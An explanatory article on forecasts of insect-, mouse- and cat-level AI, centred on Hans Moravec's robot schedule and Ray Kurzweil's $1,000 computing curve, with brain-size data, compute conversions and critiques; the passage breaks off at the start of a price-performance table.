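# Forecasts of insect-, mouse- and cat-level AI, and how they fared

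## What insect-level, mouse-level and cat-level can mean

An animal-level forecast is a prediction that machines will match a named animal, such as an insect, a mouse or a cat, by a given date or at a given amount of computing power. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1970s, usually as milestones toward human-level machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a well-known series of them in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 Scientific American article that he updated in 2008. He expected robots about as intelligent as a lizard by 2010 and robots as intelligent as a human by 2040. He gave no dates for the mouselike and monkeylike generations in between, but if the generations were evenly spaced, the mouselike one would arrive in about 2020.

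Moravec's forecast of a mouse-level robot by 2020 specified a computer of 100,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) and one new ability, learning from experience. His lizardlike robots would follow their programs and often fail when circumstances changed. The mouselike ones would carry software that turned events into rewards and penalties, such as a reward for finishing a job fast or keeping the batteries charged, and a penalty for hitting or breaking something. Over many repetitions, the robot would come to favour actions that had earned rewards. Moravec did not require it to forage, hide from predators or raise young. Depending on what they mean by "mouse-level", people could therefore fairly call the forecast right, because computers of that speed were on sale in 2020, or wrong, because no robot could live as a mouse does.

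### Hardware, simulation and behaviour

Calling an AI "mouse-level" can mean different things, and naming them separately avoids much of the confusion. *Hardware parity* means that a computer performs as many operations per second as someone estimates the animal's brain needs. *Simulation scale* is the number of neurons (nerve cells) and synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) in a computer model of a brain, regardless of what the model can do. *Behavioural parity* means that a machine can do what the animal does, such as finding its way, foraging, learning and recovering from surprises.

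In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that running a model of the mouse brain takes about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. The Blackwell Ultra, a graphics processor of the kind that runs most current AI, can calculate that fast, so a single chip is already mouse-level by the standard of hardware parity. But it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, less than a third of the lower estimate, so it cannot hold the model. Its speed doesn't produce behaviour either, because somebody still has to write or train the program that would make a robot act like a mouse.

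The worm *C. elegans* also shows that simulating nearly all of an animal's neurons is not enough to reproduce its behaviour. It has 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, models the animal from the currents inside single cells up to the movement of the body. The model manages only basic crawling, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, while a live worm follows chemical traces, seeks out its preferred temperature and learns which smells go with food. The wiring map shows how the neurons connect but not how each cell behaves. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry the currents, so the modellers used data from other species for the rest.

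Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" more strictly, for a model that matches an animal's outputs because it reproduces the causes inside the brain. A faithful emulation would also achieve behavioural parity, but a system could achieve parity without being an emulation. A robot that found its way about a house as well as a mouse does would match that part of the mouse's behaviour even if nothing inside it resembled a neuron. Moravec's forecasts were about behavioural parity. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he rated each animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. A supercomputer running a model with as many neurons as a cat has neither confirms nor refutes such a forecast.

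### Units of computing power

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. The mouselike robot's 100,000 MIPS are therefore 10^11 instructions per second. Later forecasters mostly count in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and write FLOP/s for the number per second. The two units don't convert exactly, since many instructions only move data around, but the disagreements about how much computing brains do are so much larger that treating one instruction as one FLOP matters little.

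The distinction between run-time compute and training compute matters more. *Run-time compute* is the computing power a finished system needs while it works, in operations per second. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to produce the system. A machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Moravec's figures for animals are all for run-time compute. The forecasts of the 2020s are mostly about training compute, which is a different quantity even when the estimate is based on the same brain.

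### How big the brains are

Biologists now have a nearly full count of the neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, traced 139,255 neurons through electron microscope images of one female fly, with 54.5 million synapses between them. Software had detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, but the smaller number includes only those that join two traced neurons. For larger animals, researchers usually dissolve the brain in detergent, stain the neurons' nuclei and count a sample under the microscope. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, used this method on flies and got about 199,000 neurons, over 40% more than the wiring diagram contains.

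Honeybee neuron counts vary too. The review *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a worker about 810,000 neurons, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000. The mouse figures below come from *Connectomes*, a species-by-species review of brain wiring. In *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017) counted the neurons in one half of a single cat's brain and doubled the result.

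The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it is an average over four male brains, and a second team that used the same technique on five female brains got 67 billion. Goriely concludes that the data support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion.

Synapse totals for mammals are estimates, not counts. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020) say in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide* that three-dimensional electron microscopy is impractical across a whole mouse brain, so they give minimum densities for each region instead. The mouse entry in the table covers only the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet. *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* calculates that figure by multiplying a measured density of 0.72 synapses per cubic micrometre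 by a volume of 123 cubic millimetres. Researchers usually calculate human totals by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, both of which are uncertain.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain mass | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | about 0.02 mg, synapse-bearing tissue only* | 54.5 million between traced neurons; about 130 million detected | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
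| Honeybee (worker) | about 810,000 | about 1 mg* | – | *Arthropod spatial cognition* |
| Mouse | 75 million | 0.4 g | about 89 billion, neocortex only | *Connectomes*; *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome* |
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 34.9 g | – | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Human | 86 billion (61 to 99 billion) | 1,509 g | – | Goriely |

*Converted from volume, at the density of water.

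A forecaster who scales by brain mass will put the cat further from the mouse, and nearer to the human, than one who scales by neuron count. A cat's brain is 87 times as heavy as a mouse's but has only 16 times as many neurons. A human's brain is 43 times as heavy as a cat's and has 71 times as many neurons.

The two measures can rank animals differently. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found that a brown bear's cerebral cortex weighs about nine times as much as a cat's but has almost exactly the same number of neurons, 250 million, so a bear is cat-level by cortical neuron count but not by cortex weight. Total neuron count is no better for ranking animals. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back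 of the brain that they suspect serves the animal's special needs in sensing and movement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, argues that the number of neurons in the cortex matches our intuitive ranking of animals much better. He also notes that birds pack their neurons so tightly that a small crow can have as many as a pretty big monkey, and that pilot whales, with perhaps twice as many cortical neurons as people, are an exception even to this rule.

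"Insect-level" is the loosest label. A cockroach has about 1.2 million brain neurons. Some of the smallest insects have 10,000 brain cells or fewer and still fly, mate and search for hosts, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. Moravec's figure for an insect was 1 MIPS in some places and 10 MIPS in others.

### Turning a brain into operations per second

None of the numbers in the table is a computing speed. Neurons don't execute instructions, so comparing a brain with a computer requires a conversion factor, expressed as operations per second for each gram, neuron or synapse. These forecasts depend mostly on that factor, and there are two main ways to get one.

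One way to estimate the computing power equivalent to an animal's brain is to match the function of part of it. Researchers choose a piece of nervous tissue whose job is well understood, write a program that does the same job, measure how much computing the program needs, and scale up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. The method is appealing because the estimate depends on what the tissue achieves, regardless of how it does so. However, the program may do less than the tissue does, and the rest of the brain may not resemble the sample. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

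Moravec's own estimates show how risky this scaling is, because changing only what he multiplied by raised his figure for the human brain tenfold. He recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that for his first book he scaled the retina figure up by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations per second. For the next he scaled it up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

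The other method is to count operations, by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of signals each one handles per second, then by the number of operations needed to model one signal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on such a count for the human brain, and so, in part, did the brain estimate behind the compute forecasts of 2020. Counting avoids extrapolating from one tissue to another, but it requires deciding how much biological detail matters. One operation per signal might be enough if a synapse only scales the signal, but far more could be needed if the chemistry inside the synapse matters. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an open empirical question, and report that experts disagree over whether a faithful model can stop at the level of neurons or must include individual molecules. Signals may not always be countable either, since only a few of the neurons in *C. elegans*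 seem to fire in distinct pulses.

Estimates of the computing power needed for a mouse differ about a thousandfold, depending on the method. Moravec's mouselike robot needs 10^11 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^14 in total. Both figures could be right, because the first is for acting somewhat like a mouse and the second is for modelling every neuron. By Moravec's reckoning, computer power for a given price doubled every two years before 1980 and every year in the 1990s. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so the choice of figure shifts the date of hardware parity by ten to twenty years.

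The animal names are loose even within Moravec's own scheme. He estimated that a gram of rat brain is equivalent to about 50,000 MIPS. At that rate, a mouse's 0.4-gram brain comes to 20,000 MIPS, the figure he gave for lizardlike robots in the 2008 version of his article. His mouse-level figure of 100,000 MIPS corresponds to two grams of brain, as much as five mice have.

### How to score a forecast

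Moravec assumed that greater computer power would lead to animal and human abilities, and he described in Scientific American what would count against this. If the assumption is wrong, he wrote, we will someday find skills that robots lack even after their computers are powerful enough to match the whole brain. Testing this requires judging the hardware separately from the skills. A robot's failure to behave like a mouse is little evidence against his assumption unless its computer is fast enough.

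So each forecast contains a hardware date, a capability claim and an order claim, which should be judged separately. The hardware date is the year by which a computer of the stated power should exist, at the stated price if the forecaster named one. It has to be judged against the forecaster's own figure, because using a different conversion factor could move the date by a decade or more in either direction. The capability claim covers what the machine should be able to do. The test is whether it has the abilities the forecaster listed or, if the forecaster only named an animal, whether it matches that animal's behaviour, which is much harder to achieve.

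The order claim is the assumption that machines will gain abilities in the order in which evolution produced them, with animal skills first and human reasoning last. It is easy to overlook because forecasters seldom argue for it at length. Moravec was unusually open about expecting robot intelligence to develop as a faster parallel to biological evolution, and he took the history of vertebrate nervous systems as a guide to both directions and distances. A forecast can get the order wrong even if every machine it predicts is eventually built.

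Whether a machine arrived early or late also depends on which version of the forecast is used. In the slides for an October 2000 talk, *Robots*, Moravec predicted lizard-scale machines for 2020 and machines comparable to larger mammals for 2030, about a decade later than in the magazine article.

In Moravec's forecast for the mouse-level robot, the hardware date is about 2020, when a computer suitable for a robot would reach 100,000 MIPS. The capability claim is that a general-purpose robot would get better at its chores through reward and penalty. The order claim is that this robot would come before any machine that can reason abstractly, an ability Moravec reserved for the fourth and last generation of robots.

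## Moravec's schedule from lizard to human, 1974 to 2004

Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the late 1990s, in two tenfold steps. In his 2004 account, Moravec traced his thinking to the early 1970s, when he was a student trying to make a computer perceive depth by comparing pairs of images. The laboratory's mainframe ran at about 1 MIPS, far too slow to do even this one job in real time, so doing the work of a whole nervous system had to require even more computing power.

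His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing. He joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. To quantify the disagreement, Moravec estimated how many switching operations the brain performs and compared them with switching in computer circuits. He got roughly 10^12 operations per second, a million times what the laboratory's computer could do.

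He also worked out how someone might build such a machine. The price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to a cent in 1970, and Intel now made a whole computer on one chip. He estimated that engineers could connect a million of these chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. No such programme followed. By the end of the 1970s he expected the same power in a supercomputer in about 20 years, provided people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did, but by the mid-1980s even that looked unlikely. From then on he mostly extrapolated the price of ordinary computers to estimate when a cheap one would be fast enough.

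For his first book, *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec stopped counting switching operations and started from the retina, which gave a brain estimate of 10^13. For *Robot* (1999), he used volume instead of neuron count, which raised the estimate to 10^14. A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, so by itself it should have delayed the hardware by three to seven years. But his data from the 1990s showed computing getting cheaper faster than before. This roughly cancelled out the delay, and the date for a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain stayed at about 2030.

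### From the retina to the brain

About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain, each carrying the signal for one small region of the image. For each region, circuits in the retina detect an edge or a movement about ten times a second. Moravec had long experience of writing programs that do the same for robots, and he put the cost of one detection at about 100 instructions. The arithmetic is short:

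1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

In Scientific American, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by weight. He counted only the thin layer of the retina that processes the image, which he said weighs 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy, which gives 75 million MIPS, and he rounded this to 100 million. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he compared volumes instead, took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and got 100 million MIPS directly.

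Moravec's inputs are rough. He described the processing layer as two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick. A disc of that size would weigh about 0.03 grams, which would put the brain at about 50 million MIPS. In later articles he said a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which raises the estimate again. Errors of this size move a hardware date by only a few years, so they matter far less than the choice of what to multiply by.

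Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson both commented on the 1998 paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg doubted that the brain's computing power could be estimated from the retina's. The retina is a flat, repetitive and highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. He instead estimated the number of signals in the cortex, assuming 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the brain would need 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

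Sandberg also scaled the retina by neuron count. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS. He wrote that this made Moravec's estimate too small, but on these figures it is too large. His two methods differ by a factor of up to 10,000, or about 13 doublings, which is 13 to 27 years of hardware progress depending on the doubling time.

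Moravec answered that volume was a far better guide than neuron count. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximised the computing done per unit of volume, however many cells that took. He admitted that the retina might be atypical. It has to be thin and transparent, and sight is so important that evolution may have packed the retina's circuits unusually tightly, in which case he had overestimated the brain's computing power. Or evolution might have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which need not be transparent, in which case he had underestimated it. He thought that counting signals measured how active a brain was rather than what the activity achieved.

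That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate is, and Moravec didn't always follow it. His usual rate of 50,000 MIPS per gram comes from dividing 1,000 MIPS by 0.02 grams. In the 1998 paper he also divided 100 million MIPS by 100 billion neurons to get 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, and used that rate to estimate 100 MIPS for a housefly with 100,000 neurons. The table applies both rates to the brain weights and neuron counts given earlier.

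| Animal | MIPS by brain mass | MIPS by neuron count | Moravec's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 1 | 139 | 1, 10 or 100 for an insect |
| Mouse | 20,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Cat | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | – |
| Human | 75 million | 86 million | 100 million |

The columns nearly agree for people because Moravec derived both rates from the same human total. They differ more for smaller brains, which have more neurons per gram. His mouse figure is close to what the neuron rate gives but far higher than what the mass rate gives, and for a fly the two rates give results that differ by more than a hundredfold. The schedule had no cat-level stage, but by either rate a cat falls between the mouselike robot and the monkeylike one, which was to have 5 million MIPS.

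### What *Mind Children* predicted for 2010

Critics, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2021 argument against forecasting AI from biology, have said that Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010. The date comes from *Mind Children*, in which Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to run at 10 teraops (10^13 operations per second). He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

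By 1998, at least, Moravec did not assume that AI would arrive as soon as some machine was fast enough, so the supercomputer date was not his forecast for its arrival. In that year's paper, he asked why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of real humans were available cheaply. He thought supercomputers would go on doing physics, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

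Moravec's 1988 text largely establishes that 2010 was a date for expensive hardware. It mentions the $1,000 computer of 2030 in the same sentence as the supercomputer, and page 68 has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. The 1998 paper may be weaker evidence of what he meant in 1988, because he had watched ten more years go by and may have adjusted his argument to fit them.

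The book's date for the intelligence itself is less clear. Some readers take the 40 years to mean intelligent machines by 2028, and others only a personal computer with enough power. Two pages later Moravec described the robot that would work beside people "in half a century", or about 2038. It would reason astonishingly better than a human but perceive and move only about as well. A fair reading of the 1988 forecast is therefore cheap hardware by about 2030 and humanlike machines between 2028 and 2038.

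The supercomputer half of the prediction came true early. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations per second. By then, however, he had raised his requirement to 100 trillion. The essayist Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls the $1,000 half "remarkably accurate", but that depends on how one measures the price and speed of computers.

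### From insect to human in six steps

By 1999 Moravec had a full sequence of robot stages. The insect and guppy stages covered machines that already existed or soon would, and were followed by four generations of "universal robots" that could take on any kind of physical work. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) kept the same stages but gave them more computing power and later dates.

| Stage | 1999 version | 2003 version | Promised ability |
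|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 MIPS, already in use | – | follows a few chosen landmarks along a fixed route |
| Guppy | 1,000 MIPS, within a decade | 1,000 MIPS, within a decade | finds its way reliably through unfamiliar places |
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS, 2010 | 10,000 MIPS, 2020 | does almost any simple chore it has a program for |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS, no date | 300,000 MIPS, about 2033 | improves through reward and penalty |
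| Monkey | 5 million MIPS, no date | 10 million MIPS, about 2043 | rehearses actions in a simulation and learns by imitation |
| Human | 100 million MIPS, 2040 | 300 million MIPS, about 2053 | abstracts and generalises |

Moravec's standard for the guppy stage, learned from selling robots to industry, was that a robot had to work for six months without a serious mistake. Customers sent back machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot. After six good months, he wrote, they would accept a robot being out of order for a day.

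The monkeylike robot would carry a simulation of its surroundings, including how objects behave, what they are for and what the people nearby want. It could try out an action in the simulation before doing it. Asked why there were candles on the table, it might consult the simulation and answer that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Moravec credited it with "a kind of consciousness". He expected that building the simulators would take thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather experience.

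Moravec put human reasoning last partly to follow evolution and partly because he thought the symbols in reasoning programs first had to be connected to physical things. He pointed out that the AI programs of the 1960s already reasoned abstractly almost as well as people, but only in very narrow areas, and their symbols meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A medical diagnosis program, for example, needed a practitioner to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. The monkeylike robot's simulator would supply the missing connection, and engineers could then add a reasoning program on top. A machine that reasoned well about one narrow subject therefore wouldn't have surprised him, but one that reasoned well about nearly everything before any robot could tidy a house would have seriously challenged his predicted order.

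The ten-year spacing predates the magazine article. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an interview for Wired, gives Moravec's dates as 2010 for universal robots, 2030 for fully conscious machines and 2040 for human-level intelligence. The 2030 date fits the monkeylike generation, which would put the mouselike one in about 2020.

Moravec soon changed the dates. In a talk in October 2000 he moved the lizard stage to 2020, but he returned to 2010 that December and to 2020 in 2003. In the four years after the magazine article, the human stage slipped by about 13 years, from 2040 to about 2053, although a caption in the 2003 article still predicted human-scale intelligence before 2050. He also tripled the power of the humanlike robot to 300 million MIPS while leaving his estimate for the brain at almost 100 million, and didn't explain the difference.

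The original 2040 date allowed more time than Moravec's own growth rate required. He wrote in 1999 that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak and that "at the present pace" the gap would close in 30 or 40 years. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, and he reported one doubling a year for the 1990s, so at that pace the gap would have closed by about 2019. Doubling every 18 months or two years, as computers had done in earlier decades, would take 30 or 40 years.

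Moravec also estimated roughly the same date from the pace of evolution. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, ten million times as fast. If the time evolution took is a rough guide to how hard the engineering is, robots should need about 35 years from 2003 to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution, which gives a date of 2038.

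Moravec's comparisons of robots with animals support his retina estimate less than they appear to. He had no test that compared a robot's behaviour with a guppy's. He called his robots of 2000 guppylike because they had 1,000 MIPS, the figure he had derived for a guppy from the retina estimate. His earlier comparisons were impressions. For example, he gave the rating "sluglike" to the Stanford Cart of 1980, a camera on wheels that needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles.

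### Did computing power hold AI back?

All these dates depend on the idea that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster computers. Moravec's main evidence was a long stall. From 1960 to 1990 the cost of computing fell steadily, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines and more of them, not faster ones. The price of each computer fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand, while its speed stayed at about 1 MIPS. Weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers over the same period. AI laboratories couldn't afford them, and there was little point in using them for robots. Moravec noted in 2003 that a robot's computer could replace at best a $10-an-hour driver, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

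After 1990 the power of individual machines finally rose, to 10, 100 and then 1,000 MIPS, and programs began to do things that had seemed hopeless. In 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V, with a 25-MIPS laptop, steered itself more than 95% of the way from Washington to San Diego. In computer vision, a program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track complicated grey patches with 10, and follow a road with 100. The good text-recognition programs of the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

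Hanson objected to the choice of examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because those fields plainly needed fast computers, and had gone into areas where they thought programs lacked knowledge, meaning how much they had been told about the world. Progress in the first group of fields was therefore no evidence that faster machines would help in the second. Moravec replied that the pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in working only on the conscious surface of thought, since most intuition is unconscious and needs both huge computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. This concedes part of Hanson's point, because somebody or something still has to supply the knowledge.

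Hanson also asked whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the median researcher's machine, funders could speed it up greatly by firing nearly everyone and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest machine any researcher had, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Moravec answered with a small model. He assumed 1,000 researchers with 100 MIPS each, a target of 100 million MIPS, and computing costs that halve every year, so affordable human-level hardware arrives in year 20. Firing seven in eight researchers and spending the savings on hardware brings the date forward to year 17. Keeping only ten researchers brings it forward to year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He called computer power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, and accepted that a sudden large increase in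 it would expose other bottlenecks.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate that the human brain's power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the chess work of a general-purpose computer with 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain, which evolved for other things, applied about a thirtieth of its power to chess, so he took the near-even match as support for his estimate.

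The check is weak, because nobody had measured how efficiently a brain plays chess. The one-thirtieth is the ratio between the two numbers that Moravec wanted to reconcile. If he had started from Sandberg's 10^10 MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about 1/3,000, which sounds no less plausible. At most, Deep Blue suggests that a brain's computing power isn't much less than 3 million MIPS, and even this assumes that Kasparov needed as much computing as the machine to find a good move.

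### Moravec's test and his view in 2026

Moravec wrote in Scientific American that his theory would fail if robots with ample computing power still lacked some skill. He saw no evidence of such a gap yet. If one appeared, he wrote, scientists would have the fascinating problem of finding the ability that brains have and computers lack.

The test is good in principle but hard to apply, because nobody knows when a computer has matched the brain. Moravec had already raised the requirement a hundredfold, and a defender of the theory could raise it again whenever a robot fell short. The test also sets no deadline for the programmers, though Moravec observed in 2000 that techniques tended to reach commercial robots about a decade after they first worked in a laboratory. A robot that still lacks a mouse's skills ten or more years after 100,000 MIPS became cheap would therefore count against him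 much more than one that lacks them after two.

The test also doesn't cover abilities that arrive earlier than the schedule predicts. A computer with a mouse's MIPS that could reason like a person wouldn't be evidence of a missing principle, but it would contradict the schedule's order.

Moravec stopped publishing and speaking in public a few years after *Robot*, but in 2026, aged 77, he agreed to be interviewed again. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about the interview, he thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted and won't need much longer. But he admits to a large mistake about the software. He had expected engineers to write a separate module for each ability, with rules about what the robot could and couldn't do. Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec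 didn't take them seriously because they looked to him like an imitation of something nobody understood. He was astonished when ChatGPT seemed to pass the Turing test.

In his 1998 reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that learning systems built for particular situations seemed "much superior" to neural nets for robots. His figure of 100 million MIPS was for very efficient programs that would imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at a time. He came closer to predicting how machines would learn. In his 1998 paper, he expected large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to work through big sets of training examples and copy the results into every robot sold. He never forecast how much computing that training would take.

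## Kurzweil's $1,000 curve and whether the hardware arrived

Ray Kurzweil, like Moravec, dated brain-level hardware by when an ordinary buyer could afford it. His best-known chart plots how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, beginning with the mechanical calculators of 1900. Labels mark the levels of one insect brain, one mouse brain, one human brain and all human brains together. The version in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* covers the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so constant percentage growth would make a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upward because he thought the growth rate was also rising.

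The animals matter less in Kurzweil's forecast than in Moravec's schedule. In *The Human Machine Merger* (2001), a talk he gave in July 2000, Kurzweil remarked that a $1,000 PC was "somewhere between an insect and a mouse brain", and added that mouse brains are very well optimised for mouse tasks. He didn't say what a mouse-level computer would be able to do, so his insect and mouse levels are best read as forecasts of hardware parity alone. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, reads the chart as putting an insect brain in a $1,000 computer in 2001 and argues that the insect's abilities are decades late, but this criticism concerns behaviour rather than hardware.

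The two animal levels are hard to place exactly. The chart's source note, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, lists histories of computing, Moravec's processor data and *Mind Children*, but no study of an insect's or a mouse's brain. Piekniewski's date of 2001 corresponds to about 5 × 10^9 calculations per second. Read by eye, the mouse level is very roughly 10^12, which the curve reaches in about 2010.

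### The human brain for $1,000

For the human brain Kurzweil did publish a calculation. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, assumed that the brain's computing happens mainly in the connections between neurons, and counted them:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's and twice the one Sandberg had proposed as an alternative to Moravec's. The most doubtful of the three numbers Kurzweil multiplied is the 200 calculations per second for each connection. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a LessWrong post that updates Kurzweil's chart, argued that a synapse does useful work fewer than ten times a second, which would reduce the total to 10^15 calculations per second or less.

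The same multiplication gives 1.5 × 10^13 for a mouse with 75 million neurons and about 3 × 10^10 for a fruit fly. Kurzweil's curve reaches these levels in about 2014 and 2004, only three or four years after the dates on the chart. He wrote that an estimate wrong by orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he halved the human figure to 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. He put a simulation of the important details of every neuron and connection at 10^19. On his curve, that thousandfold difference delays the date by less than nine years. If computing power per dollar doubled every 1.7 years instead, the delay would be 17 years.

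Kurzweil's dates for the human brain vary between texts, and sometimes within one.

| Text | Computer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | $4,000, in 1999 dollars | 2019 |
| Talk of July 2000 | $1,000 | about 2020 |
| 2001 essay, list of dates | $1,000 | about 2023 |
| 2001 essay, main text | personal computer | about 2020 |
| Appendix to the 2005 book | $1,000 | about 2023 |
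| Scientific American article (2008) | $1,000 | about 2020 |

Only the 2023 date agrees with Kurzweil's formula, which gives about 10^15 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020, an eighteenth of what he said the brain needs. The book's main text predicts slower progress than its appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the formula gives 2026.

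Kurzweil thought that a computer this fast would also need the right software to think like a person. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in 2001 and used nearly the same words in the 2005 book. In his 2008 Scientific American article, *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he said that the software of intelligence mattered more. He expected to get it by scanning the brain and copying its design, and he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil gave reasons to think that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially but never compared its pace with that of the hardware, so it is unclear why both should be ready at about the same time.

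### How the formula works

Kurzweil published an equation for his curve, so anyone can check it year by year:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the inner power equals 1, the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the inner power equals 3.4, the exponent is 9.4, and $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations a second. For 2023, the inner power is 3.4^1.23, or about 4.5. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 buys 1.1 × 10^16 calculations a second. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2001 and ten and a half months in 2026.

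Kurzweil explained the curve's shape with a feedback loop. Faster computers help engineers design better ones, so knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to their speed. By itself, this gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. The loop explains why the curve might bend upward but not by how much, so he relied on the record of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century for that.

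Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward are for the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than the work of a conventional processor. He considered this difference equal to about six years of progress. A fair comparison with real machines should therefore include chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and should count low-precision calculations, where each number takes up 8 or 16 bits instead of the usual 32.

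### What $1,000 bought

Graphics processors, originally made for video games, are chips of this kind. The table divides their rated speeds by their prices.

| Year | Kurzweil's formula | Full precision (32-bit) or ordinary instructions | Low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.5 × 10^9 | about 10^9 (desktop PC) | – |
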